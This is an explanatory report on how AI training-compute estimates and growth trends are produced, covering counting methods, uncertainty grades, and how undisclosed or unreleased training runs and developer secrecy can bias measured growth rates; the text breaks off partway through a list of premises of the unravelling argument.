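# Correcting AI compute trend estimates for unreported and undisclosed training runs

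## How public figures for AI training compute are produced

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. People write these large counts as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. For the largest models, policy reports most often quote a growth rate of about fivefold a year.

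The published growth rate for AI training compute comes from models whose compute the developer disclosed or an outsider could estimate. Many developers keep their figures secret, and some training runs never become public. The published trend therefore describes a non-random sample of training runs. Whether researchers can correct for the missing runs depends first on how they obtain a compute figure for each model and how they combine those figures into a trend.

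### Training runs and why their size matters

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer feeds the model text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next token. Later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers run many experiments along the way, but public compute figures nearly always refer to the final run, which produces the released model.

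The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, better algorithms and data as inputs to progress at the frontier. Compute is the easiest of the three to quantify. In 2024 Epoch AI, the research institute that produced most of the figures below, called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

Lawmakers also use training compute. The EU AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute suits regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a third party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works, and it tracks cost, so small developers mostly escape the burden. The same paper calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and recent evidence supports this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, said on December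 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had earlier backed 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California, but now recommends 10²⁵.

### One database behind most of the trends

Most public compute trends go back to a single dataset, so reports that agree on the growth of compute are often using the same data. The dataset began with 123 systems that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected by hand for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Epoch AI has extended it ever since, and it held 3,545 models by June 13, 2026. Our World in Data's widely used *Notable AI models* chart uses a copy from November 26, 2026, when the total had passed 3,700. The International AI Safety Report's fivefold growth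 rate also comes from Epoch AI.

A trend line uses far fewer models than the database contains. For one of its best-known charts, Epoch AI started with more than 2,700 entries, kept the notable models (those that meet its criteria of influence, performance, use or cost) from after 2010, and dropped any without a date or a compute figure, which left 428 models.

When a developer states its training compute, Epoch records that figure. Otherwise, Epoch estimates the compute, mainly in one of two ways.

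### Counting operations

The first method needs the model's size and the amount of training data. For each token, the model multiplies incoming numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, which comes to about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then requires a backward pass, a calculation of how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Two plus four gives the standard rule for language models:

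training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count.

Epoch AI gives a worked estimate of the compute used to train the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model on whose design most language models are based. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP for one token's forward pass. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and by the number of tokens, gives about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

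The shortcut gives a higher answer, 9.6 × 10¹⁸, with the 213 million parameters that the paper reports. This is because about 60 million of those parameters are in lookup tables, which convert words into numbers without multiplying anything. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. For a model with published details, then, the choice of calculation changes the answer by less than a factor of 1.5.

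The figures also depend on how training compute is defined. Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although chips perform 16-bit operations much faster. Public descriptions conflict on whether Epoch's headline number includes fine-tuning. Epoch's documentation puts fine-tuning in a separate column, while the description that Our World in Data reproduces adds it to the total. This made little difference while the later stages of training used little compute. In 2025, Epoch estimated that the reasoning training of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, but found that compute for such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

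### Counting chip time

Some developers publish the hardware they used and say little about the data. The second method then applies:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for each other.

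Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for one day. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Of these inputs, only the 2,500 GPU-days came from OpenAI's description of the run. Epoch assumed the 30% utilization rate and the 16-bit format, reasoning that a major company would have used that format in 2020. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Because the estimate depends on such assumptions, Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information for either method.

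For many recent commercial models, Epoch doesn't have enough information to use either method, so it relies on weaker evidence, such as reported training budgets or benchmark scores.

### How far off an entry may be

Each entry has a confidence grade, which Epoch AI defines as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Each step down in confidence widens the range by about half an order of magnitude in each direction.

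The uncertainty from ImageGPT's unknown utilisation would fit comfortably within the first grade. MedBERT, a medical language model, is "Likely" because its developers reported using one V100 for one week but left out the number format and whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Those omissions alone could change the result by a factor of four. GPT-4 is "Speculative" because Epoch pieced together its hardware and training time from secondhand reports.

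These ranges are wide enough to matter for regulation. Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold. But the interval runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so on this evidence GPT-4 could be well below that threshold or well above the one Anthropic first supported in California.

Each grade describes the least certain of three values: compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with a precise compute figure can therefore have a poor grade because its developer was vague about the dataset size.

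### From single models to a growth rate

Comparing one year's models with the next year's works badly. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) takes the median compute of notable models and gets growth of 47.8x from 2023 to 2024, followed by 1.35x from 2024 to 2025. Researchers instead plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fit a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year

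If training compute multiplies by the same factor every year, its base-10 logarithm plotted against time scatters around a straight line. If the line's slope is b, the yearly factor is 10ᵇ. A slope of 0.7 means compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 5, and doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, last updated on November 5, 2026, gives these as the current figures for frontier language models since 2020.

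The answer depends on the models and the period. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) fitted 15 systems from 2012 to 2018 and found a doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than 11x a year. With 98 models from 2010 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues got 5.6 months, or about 4.4x. Later rates lie closer together:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
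| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x | Epoch AI |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x | Epoch AI |
| Top 10 by compute at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x | Epoch AI |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x | Epoch AI |
| Notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7x | 4.3x–5.2x | Epoch AI |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x | 4x–6x | Epoch AI |

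For the fifth row, the text above the chart gives 4.4x a year, the figure people usually quote, but the regression table beneath the chart gives 4.7x. Over ten years, the difference compounds to nearly a factor of two.

The intervals in the table also leave out some sources of uncertainty. Epoch AI derives the interval for the 428-model trend from how widely the listed models scatter around the trend line. This interval does not account for models missing from the list, and Epoch states that it assumes its estimates are unbiased.

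Biased estimates distort the measured growth rate only if the bias changes over time. If every estimate were three times too high, the whole trend line would move up but its slope would stay the same. If estimates were instead accurate in 2020 and drifted steadily until they were three times too high in 2026, a true growth rate of about 4.2x a year would be measured as 5x. This kind of error is a real possibility, since McCandlish also said that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

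In 2024 Epoch AI checked its compute trend by starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and projecting forward at 4x to 5x a year. This put the largest model of March 2023 at 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The match gives the trend only limited support because the GPT-4 figure is itself one of the speculative estimates.

Extending the same projection to November 2026 gives roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP if compute grows 4x a year and 10²⁸ if it grows 5x. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was close to the projection at the time. Since then, either growth in the largest runs has slowed or larger runs have taken place without a public compute figure, and the database alone is not enough to determine which.

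### How compute becomes cost

Cost estimates also begin with chip time. A chip remains useful after a training run ends, so Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge the run only for the value that the hardware loses while it lasts. They assume that newer, better chips cut the value of an existing one by about 28% a year, which leads to this approximation:

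hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 in the formula is the number of hours in a year. ImageGPT's training run took 2,500 chip-days, or 6.8 chip-years, so by this formula it used up the value of a little over two V100s. The full calculation also includes electricity and the servers and networking around the chips.

Estimates made this way can differ greatly from other published costs. Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for GPT-4 by this method, compared with $800 million to buy the hardware outright. Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates gives figures about twice as high on average, but the growth rates since 2016 are similar, at 2.4x a year for this method and 2.5x for cloud prices. Both trends cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the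 final run once experiments and failed attempts are included.

Training costs appear to have grown faster in recent years. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch's growth rates as 2.4x a year since 2016 and 3.5x a year since 2020. Epoch's current trends page lists the 3.5x rate, along with a 49% annual rise in computing performance per dollar since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the headline growth in compute.

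The cost trend does not independently confirm the compute trend, because a model's training cost can be estimated from its compute and chips by first calculating the chip-hours. When a developer withholds both the compute and the hardware details, the model usually drops out of the cost trend as well.

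## Kinds of unreported run and how each can bias a trend

A run counts towards a compute or cost trend only if someone has reported or estimated the relevant figure and a curator has listed the run. Runs can be missing for five reasons, and the reason matters because an omission that badly distorts one trend may not affect another.

### How a run goes missing

For many public models, outsiders know the developer and release date but not the training compute. The dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models it listed for 2023.

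Developers sometimes reveal part of a withheld figure. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but did not say which ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in an 8-bit number format. Because of McCandlish's statement, Nesov now thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10²⁶, and has halved the guess for the chips involved, from about 50,000 Nvidia H100s to 25,000. Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models could still have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

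Some developers finish a model and keep it in house, for a few months or permanently. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text, and noted that labs rarely share such data. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic has not released. The August model already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, the strongest released Claude model (0.238 against 0.237). The November model, which Anthropic uses internally, reached 0.225. The charts show that these runs took place, but not how much compute they used, because loss does not measure compute. OpenAI had revealed one unreleased model of its own two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure.

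Developers also train many models that they never intend to release. Some are small trials to settle a design, and others fail partway or finish with disappointing results. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, which gives an idea of how much compute these models use.

Outsiders do not know that a secret programme has a developer to ask about. Epoch AI lists only publicly known models, so its database cannot contain models from such a programme. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread took McCandlish's disclosure to mean that covert projects are easier than planners of an international pause had assumed, since a leading model evidently needs less compute.

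Finally, a curator's rule can leave an entirely public run out of a trend. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP. Of these, 156 met its criteria for a notable model, and 84 of the 156 had a compute estimate. A trend in notable models therefore lacked 240 of the 324, 168 because of the inclusion rule and 72 because of withheld figures. A curator can also merge runs. Epoch's projections count DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

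A run can move from one of these groups to another. The public did not know about Anthropic's November model until December. It is now a known model with a withheld compute figure, and it could become an ordinary database entry if Anthropic releases the model and somebody estimates its compute.

### What the trend is meant to measure

People use compute trends to answer at least four questions. Tracking the leading developer's progress requires the largest run at each date. Epoch AI's growth rate for its whole list, 4.4x or 4.7x a year, describes the average notable model. A regulator planning its workload needs the number of models above a threshold, while someone forecasting demand for chips or electricity needs all the compute used for development.

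The table shows how each kind of missing run affects the level of each quantity, assuming that the existing figures are exact and that nobody has estimated the missing ones.

| Missing run | Largest run at each date | Average notable model | Number above a threshold | All development compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known model, withheld figure | Too low if this run is the largest | Too low or too high, depending on its size | Too low | Too low |
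| Finished, unreleased model | Late or too low | No effect before release | Too low if the threshold covers internal models | Too low |
| Experiments and failed runs | Seldom any effect | No effect | Seldom any effect | Often far too low |
| Secret programme | Too low if this run is the largest | Almost no effect | Slightly too low | Too low |
| Public model outside the curator's rule | Seldom any effect | No effect, since the rule defines the group | Far too low for low thresholds | Slightly too low |

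The largest run is the most easily biased of the four because it depends on a single model. In a year with 44 disclosed models and one secret run that used 100 times as much compute as the typical disclosed model, including the secret run would raise the geometric mean by only 11%. If the secret run was also ten times the size of the largest disclosed run, the published figure for the largest run would be too low by a factor of ten.

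In 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the public probably knows of the largest models at any given time and is more likely to miss smaller ones. The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI weaken that assumption. The latest of them have lower loss than the companies' released models, but outsiders cannot tell whether they also used more training compute.

Counts of models above a compute threshold can also be biased by leaving out models that aren't notable. Large models nearly always qualify as notable, because they cost a lot to train and often set performance records, but smaller ones often don't. Epoch AI warns that two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run, the true number of models could be four or more times its count. For a fixed threshold, this makes growth look too slow even if developers disclose as much as before. When 10²³ FLOP was near the frontier, most models above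 it were notable. As the frontier moves up, a growing share of the models above 10²³ FLOP are not notable and never enter the list.

Errors in compute estimates raise the count of models above a high threshold, because far more models lie below the threshold than above it. For example, if 100 models lie just below the threshold and 10 lie above it, placing one in ten of each group on the wrong side moves ten models up and one down, giving a count of 19 instead of 10.

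Final runs account for only part of development compute. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all the models projected for a given year together use about five times the training compute of the largest run, and that total excludes experiments. If total development compute stayed at a fixed multiple of the compute used in final runs, both would grow at the same rate. But if the multiple rose over five years from 1.2 to 4, the bottom and top of Cottier and colleagues' range, the annual growth factor for total compute would be 27% higher than for final runs. For example, total compute would grow 6.4x a year if final runs grew 5x.

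Company-wide data gives a rough comparison with the trend in training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows around 4x a year, close to the 4x to 5x for frontier training runs, but that power also serves OpenAI's customers. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows more slowly, at 3x a year. Computing power can grow faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it over time.

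### From a gap to a wrong growth rate

Missing runs, like biased estimates, distort a growth rate only if their effect changes over time. To see by how much, let the average log₁₀ compute of all models in the group at date t be a + b × t. The disclosed models average a + b × t + d(t), where d(t) is the gap between the disclosed models and all models. It is negative when the disclosed ones are smaller. A least-squares line through the disclosed models then has, on average:

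fitted slope = b + slope of d(t)

Here the slope of d(t) means the slope of a straight line fitted to the gap at the same dates. The formula holds because the line fitted to the sum of two series is the sum of the lines fitted to each. The measured yearly growth factor is therefore the true one multiplied by 10 to the power of the gap's slope.

If secrecy creates a constant gap between the estimated and true trends, it doesn't change the slope, so an analyst who wants only the growth rate can tolerate a lot of secrecy.

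Even a fairly small gap biases the growth estimate if it changes over time. Suppose true growth is 4.5x a year, and disclosed models fall steadily behind, from no gap to a factor of 3 after three years. The gap widens by the cube root of 3, or 1.44x, each year, so measured growth is 4.5 ÷ 1.44, or about 3.1x a year. Over the three years, compute grows 91-fold, but the measured increase is only 30-fold.

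For withheld figures, the gap is the product of two quantities:

d(t) = −(share of models with withheld figures) × (log₁₀ of how many times larger they are than disclosed ones)

If withheld models are always ten times larger than disclosed ones, the 3x gap in the example appears once the withheld share has risen from zero to 48%. The rising share is enough to create the gap, even though the size ratio stays constant. If withheld and disclosed models are the same size on average, the withheld share doesn't bias the trend.

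It is unclear from the published counts how the share of notable models without compute figures is changing. Since 2010, the number of notable base models has grown by 12% a year, and the number with compute figures by 18%. Epoch AI extrapolates these rates to 155 and 140 models in 2030, which would cut the share without figures from 37% in 2023 to about 10%. But Epoch also reports that the number with figures has declined since 2021. It attributes this mainly to gaps in data coverage, and notes that frontier developers have published fewer details. The long-run rates are therefore a weak basis for assuming that the share without figures will shrink.

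The bias also depends on when a gap opens. If models are spread evenly over six years and true growth is 4.5x a year, a 3x gap that opens suddenly at the halfway point lowers measured growth to 3.4x a year. If the same gap opens one year before the end, measured growth is 3.9x. A long fitting window can therefore hide a recent change in disclosure. A window that begins after the gap has opened gives the correct growth rate, as long as the gap stays the same size.

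Trend lines use publication dates, so a delayed release makes a model's training compute appear later than it was used. If every developer waits six months before releasing a model, and compute grows 5x a year, the line is 2.2x too low at each date but its slope is correct. If the wait lengthens, the slope falls. For example, suppose developers trained two models three years apart, releasing the earlier one at once and the later one after six months. Compute grew 125-fold between them, but the releases are three and a half years apart, which gives a growth rate of 4.0x a year instead of 5x.

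### Two opposite errors in the record run

The largest run needs separate treatment because unreported runs affect a maximum differently from an average. If all disclosed figures are exact, the largest disclosed run is a lower bound on the true largest run.

Measured growth of the record can still be wrong in either direction. It is too low if developers disclosed everything at the start of the period but hid the largest run at the end, and too high if they did the reverse.

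Trends based on the ten largest models at release have some of the same bias. When the leading run is missing, a smaller model takes its place among the ten. This also lowers the threshold for later models, so the list includes some later models that would otherwise have been too small.

The compute figures for leading models are estimates, and errors in them tend to bias the record upwards. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among the treatments in an experiment, derives this effect from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as high as the maximum of their expected values. In compute data, an overestimated run is more likely to hold the record than an underestimated one, so the errors don't cancel, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

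Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives its size for the simplest case. If N things are equally large and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate overshoots on average by:

σ × m(N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of one error and m(N) is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose five equally large runs all have the "Likely" grade from Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide, whose 90% interval extends a factor of 10 either way, or 1 unit in log₁₀. A normal distribution has 90% of its values within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so σ is 1 ÷ 1.645, or 0.61. The largest of five draws is on average m(5) = 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The apparent record is therefore too high by an average of 0.61 × 1.16 = 0.71 log units, or a factor of about 5, although each estimate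 is unbiased in logs. The overshoot would be 2.2x under the "Confident" grade and 11x under "Speculative".

Real runs differ in size, which reduces the problem. Arbuzov also gives a formula for this case. If the true sizes vary as much as the errors do, the run that appears largest is overestimated by a factor of 3.2 on average. For a record trend, the relevant comparison is between the highest estimate and the highest true size, and the overshoot is only about 2x. It is smaller because the run that appears largest often isn't, so the true record is higher than that run's true size. *Valuing Winners* distinguishes these two measures of the winner's curse.

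The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but compute estimates often share assumptions about how developers train their models. If the five equal runs share half of their error variance, picking the highest estimate raises the result by a factor of 3.2 instead of 5. The shared error moves all five estimates up or down together. McCandlish's remark that outsiders have generally overestimated Claude's compute suggests such a shared error.

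A constant overshoot doesn't change the estimated growth rate, just as a constant gap between disclosed models and all models doesn't. But if the evidence gets worse over time, the overshoot increases and the growth estimate is too high. Suppose five equal contenders for the record have compute estimates rated "Confident" at the start of a six-year period and "Speculative" at the end. The overshoot would rise from 2.2x to 11x, and true growth of 4x a year would be estimated as 5.3x. More secrecy can therefore make the record's estimated growth too high if outsiders keep estimating the runs, or too low if they no longer know about the largest ones.

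The two errors can also cancel by coincidence. If a hidden run is five times larger than the five runs in the example, the apparent record will be about right on average. Both errors could affect the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run.

### Rubin's three classes of missing data

Whether an analyst can repair a trend depends on why the figures are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin's classification of missing data is the standard way to describe this. Let M record whether a model's compute figure is missing, let Y be the compute itself, and let X be everything else on record about the model, such as its developer and release date. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* writes the three classes as probabilities:

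missing completely at random: P(M | X, Y) = P(M)

missing at random: P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X)

missing not at random: P(M | X, Y) ≠ P(M | X)

Compute figures would be missing completely at random if, say, a curator had worked through only half of a shuffled list of models. The half with figures would be representative of the full list, so the gap d(t) would average zero and the only effect would be a wider margin of error.

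Compute figures are "missing at random" when recorded facts explain the whole pattern of which figures are missing. The name is misleading because that pattern can be strong. Suppose that developers always disclose training compute for models whose weights (trained parameters) they publish, but for only a random half of closed models. Closed models are then underrepresented among the disclosed figures, and if they are larger, the raw average is too low. The disclosed closed models are still typical of closed models, so counting each of them twice removes the bias.

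Compute figures are missing not at random if, among models with the same recorded characteristics, the amount of compute affects whether it is disclosed. A developer might withhold the figure for an unusually large run to avoid attracting regulators, which makes the average of the disclosed figures too low. Another might withhold the figure for an unusually small run to avoid revealing an efficient method to competitors, which makes the average too high.

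*Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* explains that statisticians call the first two classes ignorable, given a further mild assumption, because standard methods work without a model of why values are missing. When data are missing not at random, the analyst has to build such a model for the case at hand.

The disclosed figures alone cannot rule out this harder class. Of Epoch AI's notable base models for 2023, 44 have compute figures and 26 do not. The 26 might be the same size as the 44, or ten times larger. The 44 known figures would be the same in both cases, but in the second case the true average (geometric mean) would be 2.4x higher.

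Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 selected AI systems and judged that their missing compute figures are unlikely to be ignorable. All 35 systems with published weights had a figure, but 19 of the 27 closed ones did not, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Reweighting would correct for missing figures by giving more weight to similar systems that have them, but this sample has no closed model from 2026 with a figure. An analyst would have to assume that closed models in 2026 resemble earlier closed models or current open ones.

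A complete record of training compute from 2019 cannot show that disclosure was independent of run size, and it is even weaker evidence about disclosure in 2026. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's 1976 definition concerns only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred. Under that definition, a year in which every developer published its compute counts as missing at random, even if a developer would have hidden a larger run had it trained one. Many later authors use a stricter definition that covers every pattern that could have occurred, which the same year may not meet.

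Rubin's classes apply most directly to known models with withheld figures, because the database has a row for each model and only one cell is empty. A public model outside the notability rule is easier to handle, because its details are available and an analyst can add it back. An unreleased model that outsiders do not know about has no row, so X is missing along with Y, and nobody knows how many such rows there should be. Delayed releases would be fairly harmless if all models waited equally long, but if developers hold back their largest models longest, the missing rows depend on compute and the most recent part of the trend is the most affected. A secret programme may never have a row, so any estimate has to start from evidence outside the database, such as chips or spending.

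## What developers disclose and why silence is hard to interpret

Withheld figures bias a trend only if the models they describe differ in size from models with published figures, so it matters which developers withhold figures and why. There is decent evidence on which developers do, but their reasons are harder to establish because developers rarely give them.

### Which models have a figure

In the Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) separate the compute figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. Most are Epoch's estimates. In a companion piece, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) says that developers rarely report figures and that half of the notable models have no figure at all. None of the leading models has a figure from its developer, and almost all of those from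 the past year lack even a rough estimate.

The list goes back to 1950 and only a small share of its models ever led the field, so Ritchie's description of the missing models as mostly frontier ones can't be true of the whole missing half. The timeline of leading models is better evidence that the gap is now at the frontier.

The label "estimated" covers very different levels of disclosure. Our World in Data counts a model's compute figure as reported if Epoch lists a developer's report among the sources for it, and as estimated otherwise. A figure can count as estimated even when the developer has published the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, which is nearly everything outsiders need to calculate its compute. Figures that Epoch guessed from benchmark scores get the same label.

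In Costa's audit of 62 systems, which uses evidence up to August 12, 2026, all 19 missing figures belonged to closed models. Costa took most of the values from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, so a figure in the audit doesn't mean the developer reported one.

Costa calls the 62 systems an audit sample, not a census, and lists four known systems that the sample omits. The finding that 70% of closed models have no compute figure therefore applies only to this sample. Every open model in the sample has a figure, but this may be partly due to how Costa chose the systems. Costa wanted to compare compute with capability and chose systems partly because they had the records needed to do so, and an open model without a compute figure would have been of little use.

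The comparison failed for lack of data. Costa measured capability by the time horizon, published by the evaluator METR, that gives the length of task a model completes half the time. All 26 systems with a time horizon are closed, and only seven of them have a compute figure.

Researchers can estimate the training compute of open models even though developers seldom report it properly. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open releases, or groups of related releases, against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. Only two met the criterion for final-run compute, while 37 met the one for training data size. Some developers published chip-hours or a compute budget but still failed the strict compute criterion, because they left out the method or didn't say which stage of training the number covered. A token count is still enough to estimate compute,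 because anyone can count the parameters in published weights.

The open-model record depends on developers continuing to publish the size of their datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes dataset size as crucial information about training compute. A developer that stops publishing information about its data, for whatever reason, may unintentionally hide its compute.

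### How disclosure has changed

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported the model's training compute. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), many frontier developers stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024. Around the same time, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* began to include models whose training compute was unknown but probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP, because listing only models with known compute would have left out models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora.

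Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Stanford HAI nevertheless writes that training compute "can be estimated independently" and has kept rising. Without the undisclosed figures, an independent estimate has to rely on weaker evidence, and Ritchie's timeline suggests that nobody has produced one for most recent leading models.

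According to the same report, disclosed parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but frontier developers stopped disclosing theirs during that time, so the flat trend may reflect only the developers that kept disclosing.

Some researchers have filled the gap with third-party guesses. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) took parameter and token counts for large proprietary models from lifearchitect.ai, a website of estimates and the only source the researchers knew of. The paper used these estimates to keep the frontier models in its analysis, and repeated the analysis without the estimates as a check. If many studies use the same source, they will share its errors.

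Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, all described in enough detail to estimate their compute. They suspected that papers using a lot of compute were more likely to give such details, but expected any selection bias to be small. Leading conferences required or encouraged authors to describe their hardware, researchers mostly trained with similar software, and compute varied by more than four orders of magnitude, so modest distortions would have little effect.

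Those reasons made sense for conference papers on image recognition, but they carry little weight for a commercial model that its developer describes in a blog post. The likely direction of the bias has also changed. Besiroglu and colleagues thought that the missing models were the smaller ones, whereas in 2026 the leading models are the ones without figures. Such a reversal lowers measured growth even if neither gap is large. If, for example, disclosed models averaged 1.5 times the average size of all models in 2021 and half that average in 2026, the ratio would have fallen by a factor of 3 in five years, and a steady true growth rate of 5x a year would appear as about 4x.

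### What the Transparency Index can and can't tell

The best-known measure of openness among AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

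The fall is hard to interpret because the index also changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this was the first edition to update the original indicators, and that the team made several harder to satisfy. The 2025 edition also scored different companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists the scores of the four newcomers: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so their addition explains about half of the drop.

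Some of the remaining drop is probably real. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies that were assessed in both years, including by 37 points for Mistral and 29 for Meta. But Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, which stricter indicators alone could explain.

Companies also became less willing to submit reports to the index team. Of those contacted, 74% agreed in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. The 2024 request led several developers to publish their training compute or hardware for the first time.

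AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published a compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, along with its energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it published none of the three, yet its overall score of 66 was the third highest, so a high score does not guarantee that a developer discloses compute. The 2024 figure was about a seventeenth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so there is little reason to think AI21 stopped reporting because of an enormous run.

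Open developers are not steadily disclosing more. Islam and Zaman scored 24 pairs of successive releases from the same model families on the same criteria. Disclosure scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On the compute criteria alone, later releases lost ten points and gained six. OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with unusually complete documentation, kept its predecessor's total score but lost the point for final training compute. These counts cover a selected group of models, and a lost point means only that the later release's documentation didn't meet the criterion.

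### The unravelling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that, applied to compute, would make missing figures easy to read. A seller who knows how good a product is will end up revealing it, because buyers take silence as a sign of the worst. The argument needs five premises:

1. The seller knows the quality of the product, and buyers know this.
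2. Disclosure is free.
3. The seller can stay silent but can't lie.
4. All buyers agree on what counts as good, and the seller wants them to think well of the product.
5. Buyers draw the correct conclusion from silence.

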